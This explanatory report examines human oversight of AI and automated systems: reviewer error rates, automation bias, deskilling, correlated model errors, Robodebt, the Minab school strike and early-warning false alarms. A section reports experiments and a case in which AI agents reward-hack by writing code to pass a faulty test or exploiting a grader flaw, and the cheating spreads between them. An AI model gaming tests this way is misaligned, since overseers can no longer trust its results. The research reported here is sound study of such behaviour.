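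Running an agent several times and taking the majority answer can reduce random errors on questions with one short answer. If an agent is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority answer from five runs will be right about 94% of the time. This method is harder to use when the agent takes actions, because five copies can't each send a customer the same refund, and one copy may delete a file before their outputs can be compared. The copies also have to work separately, since agents can pick up cheating from one another.

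Repeated attempts do little to correct mistakes that come from bias. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on analytical work that required them to decide whether to go ahead, take a different route or stop. When the right decision was to take a different route, 11 of the 13 never got a task right on all three attempts, and the failures tended to recur. When the right decision was to stop, GPT-6 Astra got a task right on every attempt if it got it right at all. Testing it only on those tasks would have given an employer a poor idea of how agents handle a change of route.

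## Whether people catch the machine's errors

A machine's mistake may do no harm if somebody notices it in time. The effect of giving machines more authority therefore depends partly on how good their reviewers are. If reviewers catch most errors, removing them will raise the error rate. If they catch few, or often overrule the machine when it is right, removing them will change little or even lower the rate. This applies to any system whose output a person has to approve, such as one that issues refunds or selects military targets.

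### When a reviewer helps

Suppose a system errs on 5% of cases. Its reviewer catches 40% of the errors but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct outputs. In 1,000 cases the system makes 50 errors, and the reviewer corrects 20 of them. The reviewer also overturns 19 of the 950 correct outputs, which leaves 49 errors, so review lowers the error rate only from 5% to 4.9%.

In general:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

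Here e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and w is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns. In the table, the reviewer stays the same and the system changes.

| System's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 2.6% |

Once the system's error rate falls below about 4.8%, this reviewer adds more errors than they remove. A reviewer can thus go from useful to harmful because the system has improved, even if they do the job as well as before. But the formula counts all errors equally. A reviewer who stops one fatal prescription and needlessly delays 20 harmless ones may still be worth keeping.

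Some reviewers catch fewer than 40% of errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is the classic explanation of why people struggle to supervise machines. In the factories, power stations and aircraft she wrote about, designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to a human operator. The operator had to watch the machine and take over when it failed, and both tasks could become harder as the machine improved.

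Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic process may handle it like a beginner. Yet the operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation does. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early for their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who suddenly has to take over has no time for that.

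Even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way of judging which of its decisions to accept, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

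She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how many errors result. The argument also fits some jobs better than others. A loan officer checking a computer's decisions can take time over each file and never has to take control suddenly, but has the same trouble staying alert if only one file in 200 contains a mistake.

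### Why a better machine may get less checking

Reviewers may also choose to make less effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an economic model in which a worker and an AI both look for the best option. The AI doesn't always find it. The worker is more likely to find it by trying harder, but dislikes the effort. If the worker and the employer want the same thing, the worker's effort helps only when the AI fails, so a more reliable AI gives the worker less reason to try.

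chance that neither finds the best option = (1 − E) × (1 − e)

For example, if a worker finds the best option 80% of the time without AI, then e = 0.8 × (1 − E) under one of the simple effort costs the model allows.

| AI finds the best option | Worker finds it | Neither finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | 60% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 75% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 8% | 9% |

A worker paired with an AI that succeeds half the time fails more often than the worker did alone. The AI reduces failures only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. An employer choosing between two imperfect systems could therefore do better with the less accurate one.

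When the worker and employer want different things, the worker tries harder if they have the final say. Athey and colleagues show that an employer may then prefer to leave a person in charge even though the AI chooses better. The employer may even benefit from installing an "antagonistic" AI, which tends to pick options the worker dislikes. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives the example of a hiring manager who favours people like himself. If the AI recommends other candidates, he has a reason to read every application so that he can argue for his own choice, though this extra effort doesn't make his decisions fairer.

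The model is purely theoretical, and it leaves out other ways to motivate people, such as paying reviewers for each error they find. If the AI is nearly perfect, the problem disappears because the worker's effort hardly matters.

Checking also takes time, so even a conscientious reviewer has reason to do less of it as errors become rarer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking one line of a financial draft takes three minutes and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, which saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

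An AI model tested as the reviewer caught 32% of faulty drafts when it checked one line, 48% when it checked three and all of them when it checked nine. If 6% of drafts are faulty, the best trade-off between time and errors is to check everything, and no errors get through. If only 2% are faulty, the best trade-off is to check one line, and about 1.4% of drafts go out with an error. Better drafts would therefore save time but let more errors through. The test involved no human reviewers, who may not weigh time against errors this carefully.

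### Teams of people and machines

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of individual scores.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The team beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

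Researchers ran the same experiment on two tasks, with equally accurate AI and participants from the same pool. The figures below are error rates.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 27% | 45% | 31% |
| Identifying birds | 27% | 19% | 10% |

Removing the person would lower the error rate for hotel reviews from 31% to 27% but raise it for birds from 10% to 27%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human reviewers are most useful in jobs that people still do better than AI, and a company that removes them from those jobs will see errors rise.

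These experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). They also again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), so more capable AI has evidently not solved the problem.

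The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers test the AI by itself. The Swedish mammography trial didn't test the AI by itself either. The papers also measured different things, including speed and creative quality, so g can't be converted into an error rate. AI agents found and read nearly all the studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

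Teams do badly partly because people ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

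In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), however, people caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations, though they followed some. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, and reviewers check that the claim meets a list of requirements. The AI was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement, and people working with it were more accurate than the AI alone on most of them. A checklist may help reviewers catch errors, because it lets them verify one point at a time.

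### What happens when the advice is wrong

People's average performance with an AI can look good even if they do very badly whenever it fails. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University test for this with a method they call Joint Activity Testing. They have people work through cases on which the AI does well, moderately or badly, and report the results for each type of case separately.

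*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the research team's largest test, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient. A good rater would be more worried about patients who went on to have an emergency. Participants saw some cases without AI and others with an AI-predicted risk, AI notes pointing out relevant data, or both.

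Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. If unaided nurses rated their concern three points higher for emergency patients than for others, a 100% fall would mean that nurses using the AI rated both groups the same, and a 120% fall would mean that they rated the emergency patients 0.6 points lower.

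A tool that improved performance by 60% when it was right and reduced it by 110% when it was wrong would still help on average if it was wrong in fewer than about 35% of cases. A hospital that looked only at the average could approve the tool without noticing how much harm it does when it is wrong. Some of the harm to participants' performance came in cases they found easy without AI.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that notes pointing to data made little difference, even when the data didn't support the AI's prediction. Participants mostly followed the solid red bar that displayed the risk. Nearly all of them were students, so experienced nurses might be better at resisting bad advice.

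Experienced people seem to catch more of the machine's errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

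Training doesn't remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

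Those doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If it came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, the doctors lost about 28 points in those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, consulting ChatGPT was optional and about 70% of participants did so. Every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the trial can't show how they would have done without it.

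These trials used far more errors than a good system would make. Reviewers of a system that errs once in 100 cases would have even less reason to be suspicious, and might catch a smaller share of its errors. But researchers choose planted errors to be plausible, so a system's natural mistakes may be easier to spot.

Doctors in ordinary practice don't always copy what AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in a trial with real patients. Software trained to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors without it did little better than chance. This suggests that the doctors were still thinking for themselves, though it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious mistake.

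### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks adenomas on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

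The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average.

Nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period, so something else may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics see more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have found less because they were busier or more tired. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted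 for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

The study's results with AI make skill loss less convincing as the whole explanation. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. Earlier randomized trials had found that AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. If only unaided skill had declined, AI should have made up for more of the decline. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

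Budzyń and colleagues interpret the gap differently. They suspect that doctors in the earlier trials had also become worse at working without AI, which would have made the AI's benefit look larger than it was.

The doctors still did 47% of their later examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. If AI did cause the drop, it probably made them less attentive rather than less skilled. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the field, reports that a prospective trial has since found that AI neither improved nor eroded doctors' skills. So skill loss from AI is plausible but unproven.

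### Making review work better

A better interface can help people notice when a machine is wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a green, amber or red light for each suggestion. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a range of 1.4 to 13.9. The combined ratings of three other language models determined the light's color, so it would give little protection against a mistake that all three shared.

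Explanations are a less reliable remedy, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that they sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. People may need feedback to catch the AI's errors. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, which gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

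With explanations but no feedback, human-AI teams did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, teams seemed to do better than that (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result. Feedback is also impossible when nobody learns the right answer. For example, when a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

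Another approach is to send reviewers only the doubtful cases. Suppose the system that errs on 5% of cases refers the 10% of cases it is least certain about, and these contain half of its errors. Of every 1,000 cases, the reviewer sees 100, which contain 25 errors. The reviewer who catches 40% of errors and overturns 2% of correct outputs would fix ten errors and add one or two. The overall error rate would fall to about 4.2%, compared with 4.9% when the same person reviews everything. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did better when people and AI divided the work, although this was only a correlation.

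But the system has to identify the doubtful cases, and the Princeton tests found that agents are poor at telling their failures from their successes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for American food benefits, with AI flagging cases that may contain a payment error and people trying to correct them.

| | Jurisdictions reaching the target if people review only flagged cases | If ordinary review also continues |
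|---|---|---|
| AI flags 60% of the errors it could detect | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all of them | 21 | 27 |

Continuing the ordinary review makes the result depend less on the AI, because people also find errors in cases it did not flag. The reviewers' skill mattered about as much as the AI's. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 24 reached it by also continuing the ordinary review.

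As Bainbridge anticipated, selective referral can make the hard parts of a job harder, because a person who no longer does the easy parts knows the work less well. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she also recommended teaching general ways of solving problems.

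Practising without the AI on real cases also means worse care for those patients if the AI is more accurate than the doctor. Practising on old cases with known answers avoids this and gives the doctor feedback. It would help less if the doctor had stopped paying attention, as the Polish doctors may have.

Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would never have the experience of running a plant manually, which the first automated plants relied on. The studies of doctors so far have mostly tested people who trained before AI was common. Someone who learns to read scans with AI from the first day may have little skill at reading them alone, unless their training includes enough work without AI.

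## Errors that are shared, rare or catastrophic

A system that makes fewer errors than the people it replaces can still be more dangerous if its errors happen all at once or if a single error does irreversible harm. An average error rate does not measure either risk.

### A thousand offices and one program

Suppose 1,000 benefit offices each judge the same unusual case, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If they judge independently, 10 offices will be wrong on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Usually between 4 and 16 offices will be wrong.

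Now suppose all the offices use one program, which also has a 1% chance of error. The average is still 10. But 99 times in 100 no office is wrong, and the other time all 1,000 are, so the standard deviation is about 100. Most real cases lie between these extremes:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Here n is the number of offices, p is the probability that each office makes an error, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two offices.

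| Correlation between errors | Average number of wrong offices | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | about 100 |

Making the shared program more accurate doesn't solve the problem. If its chance of error fell to 0.5%, an average of 5 offices would be wrong per case, half as many as with independent clerks. But in one case out of 200, all 1,000 offices would be wrong together, while with independent clerks even 30 wrong offices would almost never happen.

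Clustering matters most when harm grows faster than the number of errors. A tribunal that can hear 50 appeals a month can handle 10 wrong decisions but not 1,000. If each error does the same harm regardless of how many others occur, the total harm over many different cases depends only on the average number of errors. Shared errors can also be easier to notice, and one correction fixes them all.

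### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Organisations could avoid shared errors by buying from different suppliers, as long as the suppliers' models fail on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that the models often fail on the same cases. In one dataset, 71 models answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

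Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Kim and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues that used a different measure and reached the same conclusion about capable models. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common.

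Some of this agreement is probably due to the questions. A question with one tempting wrong answer will lead people to the same mistake too, and the study didn't compare the models with humans. But whatever its cause, the overlap weakens the common safeguard of checking one model's answers against another's. If a company ran two of the 71 models and investigated only when they disagreed, it would miss about 60% of the cases in which both were wrong.

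Using one model to grade another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

They also simulated 20 firms filling the same kind of job, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The 20% isn't an error rate, since 20 perfect recruiters would all turn away the same three quarters of applicants. But if the models misjudge a good applicant, applying to another firm may not help.

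### When a better algorithm leads to worse choices

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, this can lower the quality of their decisions even if nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this shared reliance "monoculture", by analogy with growing only one crop in a region.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate than any recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best to choose the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though the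 firms would hire better people if both used recruiters.

In an invented example, there are three candidates, one excellent and two equally weak. A recruiter ranks the excellent one first 60% of the time, second 25% and third 15%. For the algorithm, the figures are 63%, 25% and 12%. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
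|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 44.5% | 43.4% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.6% | 44.0% |

The algorithm gives the firm a better chance in both columns, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 44% chance of hiring the excellent candidate instead of 44.5%, and the chance that either hires her falls from 89% to 88%. If the first firm overlooks her, a second firm with its own recruiter evaluates her independently and picks her 72.5% of the time, while a second firm with the same algorithm gets the same flawed ranking and picks her only 68% of the time.

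The loss in this example is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better than the recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models. So for jobs and loans, theory gives a reason to avoid relying on a single algorithm but no reason to expect disaster.

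### Cheating that spreads between agents

Errors can also become correlated after deployment if AI systems see one another's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The only way to pass was to write code that produced the faulty test's expected answer, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

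Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. After an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat was usually enough to lead an agent to cheat. The figures below are for three OpenAI models.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
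|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

The 44% in the first column is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced a similar difference in another experiment to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, about one will cheat on average, and 69% of teams will have at least one cheater. If the automatic check accepts the cheat and the other agents see it, nearly all of them may do the same. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this.

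Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, having learned a method that worked. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But if the cheat had already been accepted into the record, 82% still cheated after a warning.

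Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three more rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

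Cheating carried over to new problems in some settings but not in others. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The choice of model may therefore matter more than the size of the team.

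Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The technology site tbreak describes a similar case without a planted cheater. A group of agents working on mathematical proofs solved 37 problems honestly before one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The others learned of it through a shared library, and the group cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, but they couldn't stop the rest.

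The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about another case, in which agents shared exploits on a message board. The board may have encouraged bad behaviour more than it caused it, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which involved no advanced AI, is the best-documented case of one error affecting hundreds of thousands of people. Between 2015 and 2019, the country's welfare agency demanded money from people it believed had understated their earnings while claiming benefits.

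The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person got a bill unless they could prove that they had reported correctly.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The rule spreads her $26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and hidden $13,000. Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so she owes nothing.

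Staff had previously used the same tax records to choose which cases to investigate. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting ombudsman, says the records produced about 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, wrote to the employer for payroll records. Guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried every other way to find the real figures.

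Under the new system, the agency no longer checked with employers. It planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, about 39 times the old number, so it would have made 39 times as many errors even at the same error rate. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which quotes the official inquiry at length, explains why the rate was likely to rise as well. People had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although the agency had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. In the trials, only about 40% of people had responded when the agency contacted them. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts calculated from averages, 76% of those the automated system had processed.

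One woman received a bill for $4,386, which staff cut to $508 when they recalculated it by hand.

An average helped to hide the problem. Glenn noted that about 20% of people who responded turned out to have no debt, the same share as under the old process, and he was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the agency held. But that figure doesn't show how many bills were too high, and it leaves out people who never replied. A senior official had also intentionally misled the ombudsman's office about the scheme, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026.

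The correction took far longer than a software update.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers warn that averaging may not be consistent with the law |
| July 2015 | The agency begins raising debts by averaging, with staff doing the calculations |
| September 2016 | The fully automated system starts, soon sending about 20,000 letters a week |
| December 2016 | News reports describe people with plainly wrong debts |
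| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averages alone |
| May 2020 | The government announces refunds |
| June 2026 | A court approves another $475 million in compensation |
| Mid-2028 | Payments to people who chose an individual assessment are due to begin |

Manthorpe's *Services Australia’s Income Compliance Program* (2021) gives the dates for 2019 and 2020, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the last two. Almost three years passed between the first wave of news reports and the decision to stop. The New Daily (2023) reports that there were 433,000 victims and that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them.

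Robodebt is weak evidence about the accuracy of modern AI, because the faulty step was simple division. A language model that could read payslips might have avoided many of the wrong bills, but a more capable system told to average people's pay would have produced them too. Officials had chosen that rule despite a legal warning. The case does show how much harm a bad rule can do once it can be applied without anyone having to phone an employer first.

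Michigan had a similar failure with software that accused unemployed people of fraud. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state re-examined 22,427 of its fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 and that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers a later group of about 28,000 cases and reports that, by May, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. The first group was evidently not typical, but an error rate of almost half is still very bad for accusations of fraud.

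### Maven and the school in Minab

In war, an error can kill many people before anyone can appeal. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

They used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. At that pace, an air force can hit more wrong targets even if its error rate falls.

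On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths, while a later UN mission counted 157. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall had separated the two by 2016.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from a Bloomberg report on an internal Pentagon investigation. Several newspapers repeat its findings but rely on the same anonymous officials, so they don't confirm one another. In this account, the main targeting database still listed the site as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. All the people and programs that used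 the database therefore started with the same mistake.

Two checks that might have caught the error failed. The Pentagon had cut the teams that look for civilians near targets, and none of their members reviewed the site. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at the command that ran the campaign relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence. This is an unusual kind of automation bias, because the staff seem to have trusted the software with a task that its maker says it was not responsible for.

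Palantir says that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software was to blame, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said that people keep the final authority over what to attack. Former military officials blamed people for supplying Maven with old data. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

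How much AI contributed remains unclear. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, says Maven recommended the site as a target, but Maven may only have passed on the database's classification. There is no public evidence that Claude ranked this site or that an AI system chose it independently. No one outside the investigation knows how long a person looked at the target before approving it. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

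Slower, human methods have failed in the same way. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers using outdated maps mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The databases meant to catch such mistakes did not have the embassy's current address. So removing AI would not have corrected the entry for Minab. The stronger criticism is that the pace of the campaign left people less time to notice a playground in the satellite images.

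### The case that automation could save civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that machines could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. He set out the case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A frightened soldier may shoot first at an approaching car, but a robot doesn't have to protect itself and can wait until the threat is clear. A soldier may also act out of anger after a friend dies, which a robot would not do. A robot can also combine information from more sensors than a person can follow, and record what the soldiers around it do.

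Arkin compares robots with a low human standard, citing an American army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block a robot from firing unless the shot satisfied the laws of war and the rules of the mission. He expects such robots to be better than people but not perfect, and wants armies to use them only in narrow situations where they outperform people.

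No published comparison shows that they do. Software can apply a rule about civilians much more easily than it can recognise a civilian. Military Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the same outlet that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His figure counts only missed targets, though, and a weapon that often fails to fire may endanger fewer civilians than one that fires too readily.

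Arkin's argument also applies to some errors better than others. Nobody bombed the school in Minab out of fear or revenge, and a governor that consulted the same database would have approved the strike. But automation could also help by rechecking intelligence. After the strike, Palantir added tools that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some. Software can recheck 1,000 sites in a day, which no person can do. Whether that makes a campaign safer depends on whether commanders use the time saved to examine doubtful targets more closely or to strike more targets.

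### When one false alarm may be enough

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported it as a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

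Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. Still, the incident shows why an average error rate is a poor guide to this kind of risk, since a warning system that has been right every day for 30 years can cause a catastrophe with a single error.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a serious false alarm each year, and an officer rejects 99 out of 100 such alarms. The table shows the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 30 years, assuming every alarm that nobody rejects leads to a launch.

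| Chance of a false alarm each year | Nobody checks | An officer checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 3% |
| 1% | 26% | 0.3% |

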